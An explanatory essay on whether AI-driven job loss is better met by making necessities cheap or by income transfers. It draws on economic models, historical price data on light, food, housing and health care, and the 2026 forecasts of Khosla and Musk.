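# Cheap Necessities or Income Transfers: Two Responses to Job Loss from AI

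## Lower prices or higher incomes: the two responses explained

Most working-age adults live on what they earn from work. If artificial intelligence (AI) came to do much of that work more cheaply than people can, many of them would lose jobs, hours or pay, which economists call labor displacement. Societies could protect them in two ways. One is to make necessities (housing, food, energy, transport, health care and basic communication) so cheap that a household can get by on very little. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both expect AI to make necessities this cheap. The other is the income transfer, which is money that a government pays people without receiving goods or work in return. The best-known proposals for an economy with little work take one of these two approaches. Universal basic services would supply a list of necessities free to everyone, while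 universal basic income would pay everyone regular cash and universal basic capital would give everyone income-earning assets such as company shares.

### What wages do, and what happens without them

A wage is both the price of labor and the main way an economy's output reaches households. A bus driver's pay gets the bus driven and lets the driver buy bread, heating and dentistry that other people produce. As long as bus companies need drivers, nobody has to decide separately how much bread drivers should have. If a machine can drive the bus for less, the bus still runs and the bakeries bake as much as before, perhaps more, but the driver loses the income that paid for a share of that output. This is a failure of distribution, and it can happen even while the economy is growing richer.

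The economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, put this into a small model. A person's consumption $c$ is the sum of income from work and income from everything else:

$$c = w\ell + T$$

Here $w$ is the pay for working full time, $\ell$ is the fraction of the time the person works, and $T$ is non-labor income, such as returns on shares or land, or a benefit payment. Staying alive costs $c_0$. If $w + T < c_0$, the person cannot afford to stay alive even by working every available hour, and falls in the model's "perish" region.

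Wages could fall that far because a person cannot charge more for a job than it costs to have a machine do it. In the past, people whom machines undercut moved to work that machines could not do, and it often paid better. Korinek and Juelfs ask what happens if little or none of that work remains. They call labor economically redundant once its market wage drops below $c_0$. This could happen even if a few jobs still needed a human. In their example, someone must still press the machines' on-switch every morning, but that one job does not raise anyone else's wages. A high initial cost of replacing workers would only delay redundancy. If replacing a worker in the most expensive use costs \$1 billion and that cost halves every two years, it reaches a subsistence cost of \$1,000 in about 40 years.

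The condition depends on both wages and the cost of subsistence, $c_0$. Machines that push wages down also make goods cheaper, so $c_0$ falls too. A worker whose pay halves while living costs fall by two thirds is better off. Labor becomes redundant only if wages fall faster than $c_0$. Korinek and Juelfs think this is likely if machines keep improving relative to people at turning energy and raw materials into output. Anyone who expects cheap goods alone to solve the problem is assuming that living costs will fall faster than wages and that everyone will keep some wage.

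The obvious objection is that new kinds of jobs have appeared in the past. Korinek and Juelfs cite an estimate that 63.5% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. They answer that there were always some tasks only people could do, and that no economic law guarantees this will continue. That seems right, but it means their whole argument depends on how capable and how cheap the machines become. They also deny assuming that the amount of work is fixed, an error known as the lump-of-labor fallacy. In their scenario, new jobs may well appear but would not pay enough to live on.

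Korinek and Juelfs argue that an economy can impoverish its workers and keep running. They call the objection that companies need workers as customers a fallacy, because owners of capital can do the buying and firms can buy from one another. In the extreme case, machines produce only inputs for other machines. If Korinek and Juelfs are right, producers have no built-in reason to keep everyone else solvent, so someone has to do so deliberately.

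### Displacement in late 2026

Mass displacement is still hypothetical. In November 2026 American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, where analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because the labor force shrank (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The researchers call these findings descriptive, since the gap narrows when they control for education and some of the divergence began before generative AI. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin,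 Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found that by late 2025, Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11% behind their expected employment path, relative to other firms. The whole effect came from reduced hiring in smaller firms, which employ too few people to noticeably change total employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, while *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that the most exposed graduates' initial employment was 5 percentage points lower and their earnings 13% lower. Both results can be true, because the first averages over all recent graduates and a graduate who settles for worse-paid work is not unemployed.

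Forecast job losses are larger than those measured so far. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace perhaps one worker in 11, probably during a recession. About ten workers in 11 would still earn wages, and a government could tax those wages to support the rest. In the case Korinek and Juelfs describe, hardly any wages are left to tax, so the money has to come from owners of machines, land and other assets. "Job loss from AI" covers both situations, but any scheme that pays people would be much harder to fund in the second.

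### Real income

A household's real income, which determines how much it can buy, is its money income divided by the cost of a basket of goods. American hourly wages rose by 3% over the year to November 2026 while prices rose by 3.7%, as Rainey reports, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less on average. Cheaper necessities raise real income by lowering the cost of the basket, and transfers raise it by adding to money income. In the survival condition, the first response lowers $c_0$ and the second raises $T$.

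A third possible response is to hold up $w$. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, argues that governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments and use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The more this succeeds, the less need there is for lower prices or income transfers.

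The basket must include what poor households buy. A family that spends most of its money on rent may gain nothing even if televisions become almost free. The relevant measure is therefore the relative price of each necessity, meaning its price compared with other goods or with wages. The general inflation rate can hide changes in these relative prices.

### Three sources of a low price

A necessity can be cheap for the buyer because it costs little to produce, or because a government subsidizes part of a high cost. A public body can also provide it free and bear the entire cost, as many countries do with schooling. These may look alike to the buyer, but keeping the price low depends on low production costs in the first case and on continued public funding in the other two.

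A subsidy lasts only as long as the legislature funds it, or at least doesn't cancel it, and a fiscal crisis can threaten even a popular one. Free provision depends on the budget in the same way. It can also get worse without a formal cut, since people wait longer at a free clinic when the government underfunds it. Only low production costs can keep prices down without continued budget approval, as happens with bread when many competing growers know how to produce grain cheaply.

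A low production cost becomes a low price only if sellers pass it on, and they have little reason to do so when a patent, a license or a ban on new building keeps competitors away. Lowering prices through cheap production therefore depends on politics too, through the rules on who may produce and how much. Supply expansion means loosening such rules, for example by allowing more homes on a plot of land. The rules have to be changed, sometimes against fierce opposition, but the gain can then last without the annual appropriation that a subsidy needs.

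### A basket of $2,000

In an invented example of how the two responses interact, a household needs a basket that costs \$2,000 a month, including \$800 for housing. Machines then cut the price of everything except housing by 80%. Later, rents rise by a quarter.

| Monthly cost | At the start | Everything but housing falls 80% | Rents then rise 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $800 | $800 | $1,000 |
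| Food | $400 | $80 | $80 |
| Transport | $300 | $60 | $60 |
| Health care | $300 | $60 | $60 |
| Other | $200 | $40 | $40 |
| Whole basket | $2,000 | $1,040 | $1,240 |
| Shortfall with no income | $2,000 | $1,040 | $1,240 |
| Shortfall with a $1,000 payment | $1,000 | $40 | $240 |

The fall in prices greatly helps someone who earns \$2,000 a month, because that income used to buy one basket of necessities and now buys 1.9. Someone with no income could not buy a basket before and still cannot. Lower prices alone would meet that person's needs only if every necessity became free, and in this basket housing alone still costs \$800 a month.

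The \$1,000 payment would have covered half of the old basket, and it covers 96% of the new one. The price fall nearly doubles what the payment can buy, and the payment lets a jobless household benefit from the price fall. But rising prices for whatever stays scarce can absorb the payment. When the rent goes up by \$200, the household's shortfall grows from \$40 to \$240, even though its payment and the price of food haven't changed.

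The price fall also makes rent matter more. Housing was 40% of the original basket and is 77% of the cheaper one. A 25% rise in rents would have raised the cost of living by a tenth before the price fall, but would raise it by almost a fifth afterwards. As machines get better at producing everything else, a household's security depends more on the few things they do not make cheaper. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) describes a similar pattern for a whole economy, in which machine-made goods keep getting cheaper and the inputs that only people can supply become the bottleneck. Land in places where people want to live could be another bottleneck.

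How much higher incomes raise rents depends on how quickly builders can add homes. If they can build quickly, tenants' extra spending leads to more housing, and rents need not rise much. Otherwise, tenants bid against one another for the same homes, and rents go up.

### Two kinds of capture

If rents rise because tenants have received a government payment, landlords end up with part of the money meant for tenants. This is economic capture, in which the sellers or owners of something scarce take a gain meant for others through higher prices or rents. It can happen without a conspiracy or a change in the law. Economists use the term incidence to describe who ends up with the benefit of a subsidy or the burden of a tax, regardless of who formally receives or pays it. In the example, if the payment caused the whole rent increase, a fifth of the payment's benefit would go to landlords.

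Economic capture can also keep buyers from getting the full benefit of cheap production. Pass-through is the share of a fall in production cost that reaches buyers as a lower price. Suppose that goods other than housing at first sell at cost, that their cost then falls by 80%, and that sellers face so little competition that they pass on only half of the saving. The basket then costs \$1,520 a month instead of \$1,040, and the sellers keep the other \$480.

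In political capture, people with power change the rules so that a benefit shrinks, ends or goes to them. A government might restrict a payment to its supporters, or divert the fund that finances it. Often the least visible way to cut a payment is to leave the amount unchanged. A payment fixed at \$1,000 loses about 30% of its buying power in ten years if prices rise by 3.7% a year, without any politician voting for a cut. Rule changes threaten cheap goods too. Incumbent producers can lobby for a tariff or a licensing requirement, and homeowners can lobby for tighter limits on building. But a legislature can usually erode a transfer just by waiting, while making bread expensive would require it to act against a technique that many producers already know.

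Korinek and Juelfs observe that machines able to make labor redundant would produce so much that sharing more of it should "in principle" be easy. But the owners of these resources might not agree to share them, or might agree at first and later stop.

### Four questions for each case

Economies have already run many partial versions of both responses. Some necessities became cheap and others stubbornly did not, and several governments have paid people money that they did not work for. Four questions make such cases comparable:

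- How far did prices or incomes move? A fall in the price of one good may barely change the cost of a basket, and a generous-sounding payment may buy little.
- Who had to keep agreeing for the gain to last? The answer might be a parliament at every budget, a single ruler, or nobody in particular.
- What leverage did the beneficiaries have? Political leverage is the ability to make those in power bear a cost if they ignore your interests, through votes, strikes, unrest or withheld custom.
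- Who else took a share of the gain? Landlords, manufacturers, middlemen and treasuries are the usual suspects.

Most of these cases predate AI, so they are evidence by analogy. The analogy is fairly good for prices, since a landlord with the only vacant flat in town can charge more whether the tenant's money comes from a salary or from the state. It is weaker for politics, because in the historical cases most people around the beneficiaries still worked for a living and could pay taxes or go on strike. A population whose labor nobody needs would have no wages to tax and could not strike.

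## Lighting, food and hospital care: which necessities became cheap over two centuries

Artificial light is probably the best-measured case of a necessity whose price fell almost to nothing. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus wanted to know the price of light, regardless of the device that produced it. He burned 9 kilograms of firewood, then lit a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil, and measured the brightness of each with a light meter. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* reports that the wood lasted three hours, while an eggcup of oil burned all day and more brightly.

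### Light priced in hours of work

A lumen measures how much visible light a source gives off, and a lumen-hour is one lumen lasting one hour. A candle gives about 13 lumens, so 1,000 lumen-hours is one candle burning for 77 hours, or an old-fashioned 60-watt bulb burning for about 70 minutes. Nordhaus then worked out how long a person had to work to obtain that much light. Once people earn wages, this "time price" is simply

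$$\text{time price} = \frac{\text{money price}}{\text{hourly wage}}$$

and it allows comparisons across centuries in which the currency changed its value many times.

*Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, published on the libertarian Cato Institute's site Human Progress, reports the results of William Nordhaus's 1996 study. Gathering enough wood for 1,000 lumen-hours of light took a Paleolithic worker 58 hours. By 1800 the same light took 5.4 hours of work, by 1900 about 13 minutes, and by 1992 less than half a second. The work needed fell about 45,000-fold between 1800 and 1992.

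Much of this came from getting more light out of each unit of energy:

| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Open wood fire | 0.002 |
| Spermaceti (whale-wax) candle | 0.10 |
| Early town-gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

A fluorescent bulb is almost 700 times as efficient as a candle. The remaining fall in the time price of light, a factor of several dozen, must have come mostly from energy becoming cheaper relative to wages. Part of the overall fall therefore reflects higher pay.

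Ordinary price indexes missed most of this fall because they follow the prices of particular products. Suppose it costs the same to burn a candle for an hour as to run a bulb for an hour. A statistician who tracks candles until households switch, and bulbs afterwards, records no change in price, although the bulb is almost 100 times brighter, which makes light about 99% cheaper. Statisticians now try to correct for such improvements. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2000), which compiles the American consumer price index, described one method, the hedonic model, which estimates how much of a product's price buyers pay for each of its features. The agency can then estimate how much of a price increase reflects a better product.

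Nordhaus's result doesn't depend on his choice of unit. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* reports British prices in inflation-adjusted pounds, which leaves out wage growth. A million lumen-hours of light cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, a 16,000-fold fall.

Households saved much less than one might expect from these numbers. The average person in Britain used about 1,100 lumen-hours of light in 1800 and 11,800 times as much in 2000, according to Our World in Data. At Nordhaus's prices for 1800 and 1992, a year's light took about six hours of work to buy in 1800 and an hour and a half in 2000. This estimate is rough because only the consumption figures are specifically British. People took nearly all of the gain as more light, so a household that could already afford its few candles needed to earn only slightly less.

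### Food, clothing and televisions

Food takes a much bigger share of income than light, so cheaper food frees more money. American consumers spent 17.0% of their disposable income on food in 1960 and 9.5% in 2019, according to a US Department of Agriculture release reprinted by Agri Marketing. *Share of disposable personal income spent on food continues to decline* (Zeballos and Sinclair, 2025) puts the share at 10.6% for 2024. The department revises these figures by several tenths of a point between editions, so the apparent rise since 2019 may be partly due to changes in method.

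The share spent on food would have fallen even if food had stayed equally expensive, because people whose income doubles do not eat twice as much. More than half of the 2024 spending also went on restaurant meals and other food away from home, where customers pay largely for cooking and serving. Between January 2000 and October 2026, grocery prices rose by 94%, slightly less than prices in general, while prices for food away from home rose by 140%.

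Manufactured goods did better. Clothing cost only 9% more in October 2026 than in January 2000, although the overall index had doubled, and durable goods such as cars, furniture and appliances cost 1% less. Televisions had the largest fall, down 98% since 1997 according to Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed* (2026). But much of that fall is the statisticians' adjustment for bigger and better screens, and a new set still costs more than a fiftieth of what one cost in 1997. For a household with very little money, the price of the cheapest adequate version matters more than the quality-adjusted price, and it usually falls more slowly.

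### What became more expensive

The table below compares the January 2000 index levels with those in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The hospital and education figures also use FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026), a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The separate figures for college and child care come from an investment newsletter, Global Markets Investor's *The rise in the prices of necessities this century has been massive*.

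| Item | Price change since January 2000 | Latest month |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital and related services | +285% | January 2026 |
| Tuition, school fees and child care together | +195% | October 2026 |
| College tuition and fees | +194% | June 2025 |
| Child care and nursery school | +152% | June 2025 |
| Rent | +150% | October 2026 |
| Household electricity and piped gas | +149% | October 2026 |
| All medical care | +133% | October 2026 |
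| **All items** | **+100%** | October 2026 |
| Transportation | +100% | October 2026 |
| Groceries | +94% | October 2026 |
| Clothing | +9% | October 2026 |
| Communication | −23% | October 2026 |

Communication was the only necessity that became cheaper in dollars. The prices of housing, energy and health care rose faster than the average price. In lighting, bulbs kept improving while electricity became more expensive relative to other goods.

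Some of these increases also affect certain households more than the average suggests. According to Fortune (2026), day care and preschool make up just under 0.7% of the index because the weights reflect average spending across all households, including those without children. A family that pays for day care may spend many times that share of its budget on it. A government cash payment adjusted each year for inflation has the same problem. It would have doubled since January 2000, but rents rose by 150%, so it would now rent about 20% less housing.

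Human Progress' *Rethinking the Cost of Living with Mark Perry's "Chart of the Century"* compares the prices of 14 items with hourly wages over the 25 years to December 2025. Ten items rose in dollar price, but only five took more hours of work to buy. Consumer prices rose by 92.6% and average hourly wages by 131.1%, so an hour's pay bought a fifth more of the average basket. Counting hours of work is a fair correction to charts that show dollar prices alone, but it applies only to people who earn wages. Someone whose dollar income stayed the same for those 25 years could buy about half as much at the end.

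The most alarming cost increases have also slowed. Noahpinion's *Service costs aren't exploding anymore* argues that health spending has leveled off as a share of the American economy. College tuition rose more slowly than overall inflation from 2021 until September 2026, when it was up 4% from a year earlier, according to the US Inflation Calculator (2026). These slowdowns have not returned prices to their earlier levels.

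### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol proposed in the 1960s that services become expensive because other industries improve. An imaginary economy with two products and 100 hours of labor shows how. One hour of labor produces either one shirt or one hour of child care. The wage is \$20 an hour and there are no other costs, so each product sells for \$20. Households want one hour of care for every shirt, whatever the prices.

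Now a new machine lets a worker make ten shirts an hour. Shirt makers earn more from each worker, so they compete for workers and the wage rises, say to \$60. Nurseries have to pay \$60 as well or their staff will leave to make shirts. An hour of care still takes an hour of work, so its price rises to \$60. A shirt now takes only a tenth of an hour to make, so it costs \$6.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
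| Hourly wage | $20 | $60 |
| Price of a shirt | $20 | $6 |
| Price of an hour of care | $20 | $60 |
| Shirts produced | 50 | 91 |
| Hours of care produced | 50 | 91 |
| Share of spending that goes to care | 50% | 91% |

Care has become ten times as expensive as a shirt although nothing about care got worse. The \$60 wage is arbitrary, but any other wage would give the same ratio, because the relative price depends only on productivity:

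$$\frac{p_{\text{care}}}{p_{\text{shirt}}} = \frac{w/A_{\text{care}}}{w/A_{\text{shirt}}} = \frac{A_{\text{shirt}}}{A_{\text{care}}}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $A$ is output per hour of work.

For a wage earner this "disease" is mild. An hour of care still costs an hour's pay, and shirts have become almost free. A pensioner with a fixed \$20 could once buy an hour of care and can now buy 20 minutes. The same technical progress makes the worker better off but can make a pensioner who needs a lot of care worse off. People who live on transfers are in the pensioner's position unless their payments rise with wages.

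American spending has moved in the direction Baumol described. The weight of services in the consumer price index rose from 57.9% at the end of 1999 to 63.3% in September 2026, while the weight of clothing fell from 4.7% to 2.5%.

His mechanism does not explain all of the price increases, though. If workers in a service become no more productive and their pay rises like everyone else's, the price should rise about as fast as wages, which went up by 131%. Medical care as a whole fits this pattern well, and child care fits it fairly well. But hospital prices rose by 285%, so an average worker must work about two thirds more hours to pay for a hospital stay than in 2000. Possible reasons for the extra increase include more staff per patient, faster pay growth for professionals, weak competition, and better treatment that the index wrongly records as a higher price, as older indexes did with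 light. Rent is a different case because it pays largely for land and for homes that local rules keep scarce.

### Weak links

The invented economy also has a limit on growth. Shirt productivity rose tenfold, but output of shirts and care rose by only 82%, because nurseries needed most of the labor. If shirts required no labor at all, output could at most double. In general, if machines take over a fraction $s$ of the work at no cost, and people want the products in fixed proportions, output can grow by a factor of at most

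$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Automating half the work doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks.

This is roughly what growth economists expect of AI. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Industries that improve quickly shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, and the tasks that machines cannot do take a growing share of spending. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls those tasks weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. He observes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which one. He concludes that large gains will come late, once AI has taken over the vast majority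 of weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for the same pattern in American economic history. Their preliminary estimates suggest that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. On this account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving humans to rapidly improving machines, so the benefit builds up over decades.

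Critics accept the mechanism but dispute its importance or its timing. Coey (2025) argues that slow measured growth is compatible with a transformed life, because a product that becomes abundant loses its price and drops out of the statistics. Lighting fits this argument, since its price has fallen 16,000-fold and it is now a small item in household budgets. The argument applies least to necessities that stay scarce, such as housing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects automation to arrive much sooner than Jones does. Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, while the blog post expects at least 30%. If the post is right, few services would soon still suffer from cost disease.

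Mass displacement would also disrupt the competition for workers that Baumol's account depends on. Nurseries had to pay \$60 because their staff could earn \$60 elsewhere. If shirt factories stopped hiring altogether, former shirt makers would apply for nursery jobs, and pay there could fall, which would make care cheap by making its workers poor. Or demand for the remaining human work might grow fast enough to keep its pay high, as the weak-links argument implies, and care would stay expensive for anyone without one of those jobs.

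### Lower prices for richer shoppers

Even among goods that became cheaper, the gains were uneven. In *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, Jaravel (2018) used shop scanner records to compare what American households at different income levels paid between 2004 and 2015. Prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the retail goods bought by the poorest fifth than for those bought by the richest fifth. Counting the benefit of newly available products widened the gap to 0.88 points. Across everything households consume, the gap was 0.37 points, which would add up to about 4% over 11 years.

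Jaravel found that growing demand from the rich held down the prices of the products they buy. When spending on a type of product grows, more firms bring out new versions, and existing sellers have to hold their prices down to keep customers. Incomes at the top grew fastest, so firms introduced more new products in the categories high earners buy. To check that demand was the cause, he used a shift-share design, which predicts each product's demand from who was already buying it and how fast those groups were growing nationally. Products with faster predicted growth gained more variety, and the prices of their existing versions rose less. Jaravel calculates that this response to demand explains more than half of the inflation gap.

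Jaravel's finding casts doubt on the hope that AI will make things cheap for people without work. If income moves from workers to the owners of machines, firms should introduce more products for those owners and compete harder for their spending, so prices would fall first and furthest on what owners buy. Income transfers could counteract this by giving firms a reason to compete for poor households' spending. They may therefore lower the prices recipients pay where new sellers can enter easily, but they tend to raise rents in cities that block new homes. Jaravel's evidence comes from ordinary retail goods, so we can infer little from it about hospitals or housing.

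### What cheap light depended on

Once many manufacturers knew how to make an efficient bulb, cheap light, like cheap bread, didn't depend on a yearly vote, but reaching that point required law and politics. Thomas Edison needed investors to pay for a power plant and wires, and patents to protect his ideas, according to a WFDD radio report. A patent also gives its owner a temporary monopoly, so competitors couldn't freely use the invention covered by Edison's main lamp patent until it expired in 1894.

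At first, buyers could use older kinds of lighting instead of electricity. Gas lamps became about 13 times as efficient between 1800 and 1950, and in Britain electric light became cheaper than gas only in the 1920s. An electricity company that charged too much would have lost customers to gas or kerosene. This alternative gave buyers leverage without a vote, but such leverage weakens once the older technology disappears. Because a town usually has only one set of power lines, public commissions were given the power to set electricity rates in Wisconsin, New York and then most other American states, beginning in 1907.

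Cheap production alone did not bring cheap light to everyone. Kerosene remained the main source of light in many rural parts of the United States until a federal program extended electricity there in the 1930s and 1940s, according to BuildingGreen. Connecting these areas required a lot of public money, but once a government has built a line, it does not have to keep paying each customer's bill.

Most households also had rising wages throughout this period. This mattered less for light than for other necessities, because the inflation-adjusted price of light fell so far that even a very small income could buy plenty of it. American groceries and clothing since 2000 are more typical. Their dollar prices rose, but they became more affordable because pay rose faster. A person without a job doesn't benefit from that rise in pay unless they receive a share of it.

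## The forecast that AI will make expertise nearly free, and prices since 2023

Baumol's cost disease would no longer apply to health care, teaching and law if machines could do the work of doctors, teachers and lawyers. Vinod Khosla expects that they soon will. In his 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, he estimated that within 25 years AI would be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of all jobs, or about two thirds of all work. In his 2025 slides of the same title, he moved the date up to around 2030.

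### Living on $30,000

A human specialist sees one patient at a time and has to charge for that time. An AI system is expensive to develop, but each further consultation uses only some computing. Khosla concludes that the expertise of oncologists, engineers, tutors and lawyers will become nearly free. He expects physical work to become cheap too, with household robots renting for a few hundred dollars a month. Competition would force sellers to pass their savings on. He predicted in an interview for Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026) that by 2040 an income of \$30,000, or perhaps only \$10,000, would buy much more than \$100,000 does now.

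For \$30,000 to buy what \$100,000 buys now, prices must fall by 70%, or about 8% a year from 2026 to 2040. The \$10,000 version needs a fall of 15% a year. Khosla says that labor makes up \$15 trillion of American output and that most of this cost will disappear. The \$15 trillion is about half of the economy, so if all of it disappeared and sellers kept none of the saving, goods that cost \$100,000 today would still cost about \$49,000. The other half pays for machines, buildings, land and profits, and much of that would also have to disappear to reach \$30,000. Some of it could, because cheaper labor makes machines cheaper to build. Land doesn't get cheaper this way, and Khosla calls housing the hardest problem. He also exempts heart surgery and similar procedures from his forecast of nearly free health care.

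He would supplement low prices with tax-funded income support. In *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted by the website Kritik Bakis, he proposes taxing capital gains like ordinary income, which he says would raise about \$400 billion a year. The money would first replace part of the income of people who lose work to AI. Any remainder would refund the income tax of Americans earning under \$75,000. After 2030 he would add a 20% tax on AI computing and on revenue from robots that replace workers. He also proposes a federal program to offer medical care, tutoring and legal aid by AI for "just a few dollars per citizen".

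Khosla thinks these taxes could approach \$1 trillion a year by the late 2030s. Split equally, that is about \$2,900 per American, too little to live on even at the lowest prices he forecasts. If the money went only to people without other income, it could pay 33 million of them \$30,000 a year, or 100 million of them \$10,000. His two forecasts therefore depend on each other, because the same tax revenue can support more displaced workers as the cost of living falls.

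### Musk's checks without inflation

Elon Musk wants the government to send people much larger sums. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses* reports that he called for a "universal high income" in the form of federal checks in an April 2026 post. He argued that this would not cause inflation because AI and robots would increase output by far more than the government increased the money supply.

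His reasoning follows a standard identity:

$$MV = PY$$

Here $M$ is the amount of money, $V$ is the number of times a year that people spend each dollar, $P$ is the price level and $Y$ is the amount of goods and services sold. If $V$ stays the same and the government increases the money supply by half while output doubles, the price level falls by a quarter. So the claim is arithmetically sound, provided that output grows that fast and does so before the checks go out. Output could grow too late, because robot factories take years to build and a government can create money in an afternoon.

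Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has campaigned for a basic income for decades, supports the checks but rejects Musk's way of financing them. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he calls the claim that they won't cause inflation possible but wishful. He expects that the government would at some point have to restrain other people's spending to make room for the recipients', and he thinks taxing the rich is the best way to do it. Musk's post doesn't mention taxes. If Widerquist is right, the checks, like any other transfer, need the continuing consent of the people who pay those taxes.

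Pratyush Rai, who runs the company Merlin AI, objected that people with high-income checks would all compete for the same houses, land and schools. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* reports that when users asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, Musk replied that everyone could have one because output would be several orders of magnitude higher. Robots might well build many more tall buildings, but the land beside any particular park would still be limited.

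In July 2026 Musk went further and predicted that money would not matter by 2036. Khosla replied that this would be true only if politics permitted the abundance (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Both men, then, want transfers as well as cheap goods, and both stand to profit if people believe them. Khosla invested \$50 million in OpenAI in 2019, when it was worth \$1 billion, and by early 2026 investors valued it at \$780 billion (Shontell, 2026, *Famed investor Vinod Khosla predicts free AI labor*). He has also backed a fusion company, and his forecast of free energy relies on fusion. Musk's company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot. These stakes are a good reason to check the forecasts against other people's numbers, though they don't make the forecasts wrong.

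### What a central bank can undo

Khosla and Musk both predict deflation, a fall in the general price level. Central banks try to prevent it, partly because debts stay fixed in dollars. If prices and wages halve, a borrower has to work twice as many hours to repay a mortgage. A central bank can respond by cutting interest rates or creating money until prices stop falling. US Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh told senators in July 2026 that AI investment would probably raise measured prices over the next year, but that whether this became inflation was "up to the Federal Reserve", as Axios' *Warsh* (2026) reports. Whether AI's downward pressure on prices becomes deflation is likewise up to the central bank.

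The central bank cannot change how much labor, land and energy it takes to produce one good compared with another. Those relative amounts determine what an economy can produce. For example, in the invented \$2,000 basket from the first section, machines cut the price of everything except housing by 80%. In the last column, the central bank then raises all prices and wages in proportion until the basket costs \$2,000 again.

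| | At the start | Prices fall | Central bank offsets the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $800 | $800 | $1,538 |
| Everything else | $1,200 | $240 | $462 |
| Whole basket | $2,000 | $1,040 | $2,000 |
| Monthly wage | $2,000 | $2,000 | $3,846 |
| Baskets the wage buys | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Baskets a fixed $1,000 payment buys | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The worker can afford 1.92 baskets whether prices fall or the central bank offsets the fall. Someone living on a fixed \$1,000 can nearly afford the basket if prices fall, but gains nothing from the machines' extra output if the bank offsets the fall, because the whole gain has gone into wages and profits. Adjusting the payment for inflation would not help in that case, since measured inflation is zero. The payment would have to rise with average incomes for the recipient to share in the gain.

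The Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation, so Khosla's forecast is unlikely to come true as he states it. A dollar in 2040 will probably buy less than it does now, however good the machines are. If he is right about the technology, people who own assets or still earn a wage would have much higher dollar incomes. The hope that cheap production will support people without any income depends on dollar prices falling, which central banks are instructed to prevent.

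### Free doctors and the health bill

Health care is a fair test because both men give it as their first example. At the White House in September 2026, Musk said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he can get (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance'*). American spending data put an upper limit on what free doctors alone could save.

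The United States spent \$5.28 trillion on health in 2024, or \$15,474 per person. Physician services accounted for 15.7% of it, according to *National health expenditures, 2024* by Hardiman (2026), an economist at the American Medical Association. CMS's *NHE Fact Sheet* reports 21.0% for a broader official category that also includes outpatient clinics. Spending on physician services also pays for nurses, receptionists and rent, which an AI doctor would not necessarily replace. *The Earnings and Labor Supply of U.S. Physicians*, by Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues, used tax records from 2005 to 2017 to isolate what doctors themselves earn, which averaged \$350,000 a year and totaled 8.6% of health spending.

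| What falls to zero | Share of health spending | Saving per person | Still to pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own earnings | 8.6% | $1,330 | $14,140 |
| Physician services | 15.7% | $2,430 | $13,040 |
| Physician and clinical services | 21.0% | $3,250 | $12,220 |

If every American doctor's services became free, the country would save less than a sixth of its health spending. Spending grew 7.2% in 2024, and at that rate it would return to its original level in about two and a half years. Hospitals cost twice as much as doctors' services, and the rest goes on drugs, nursing homes, dentistry, equipment, insurers' overheads and other things.

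Khosla would reply that this leaves out indirect savings, since a free AI doctor available at night may catch a disease before it requires a hospital. He thinks these savings would exceed the cost of his federal program. But to halve American health spending, AI would have to make all physician and clinical services free and also cut all other health spending by 37%.

Easier access to doctors could also raise medical spending, because doctors order tests, prescribe drugs and refer patients for surgery. TechTarget reports that spending on physician and clinical services grew by 8.1% in 2024, while their prices rose by 1.8%. Most of the growth came from people using more care. A higher hospital bill could be worth paying if AI doctors find illnesses that now go untreated, but it would not lower the income a household needs.

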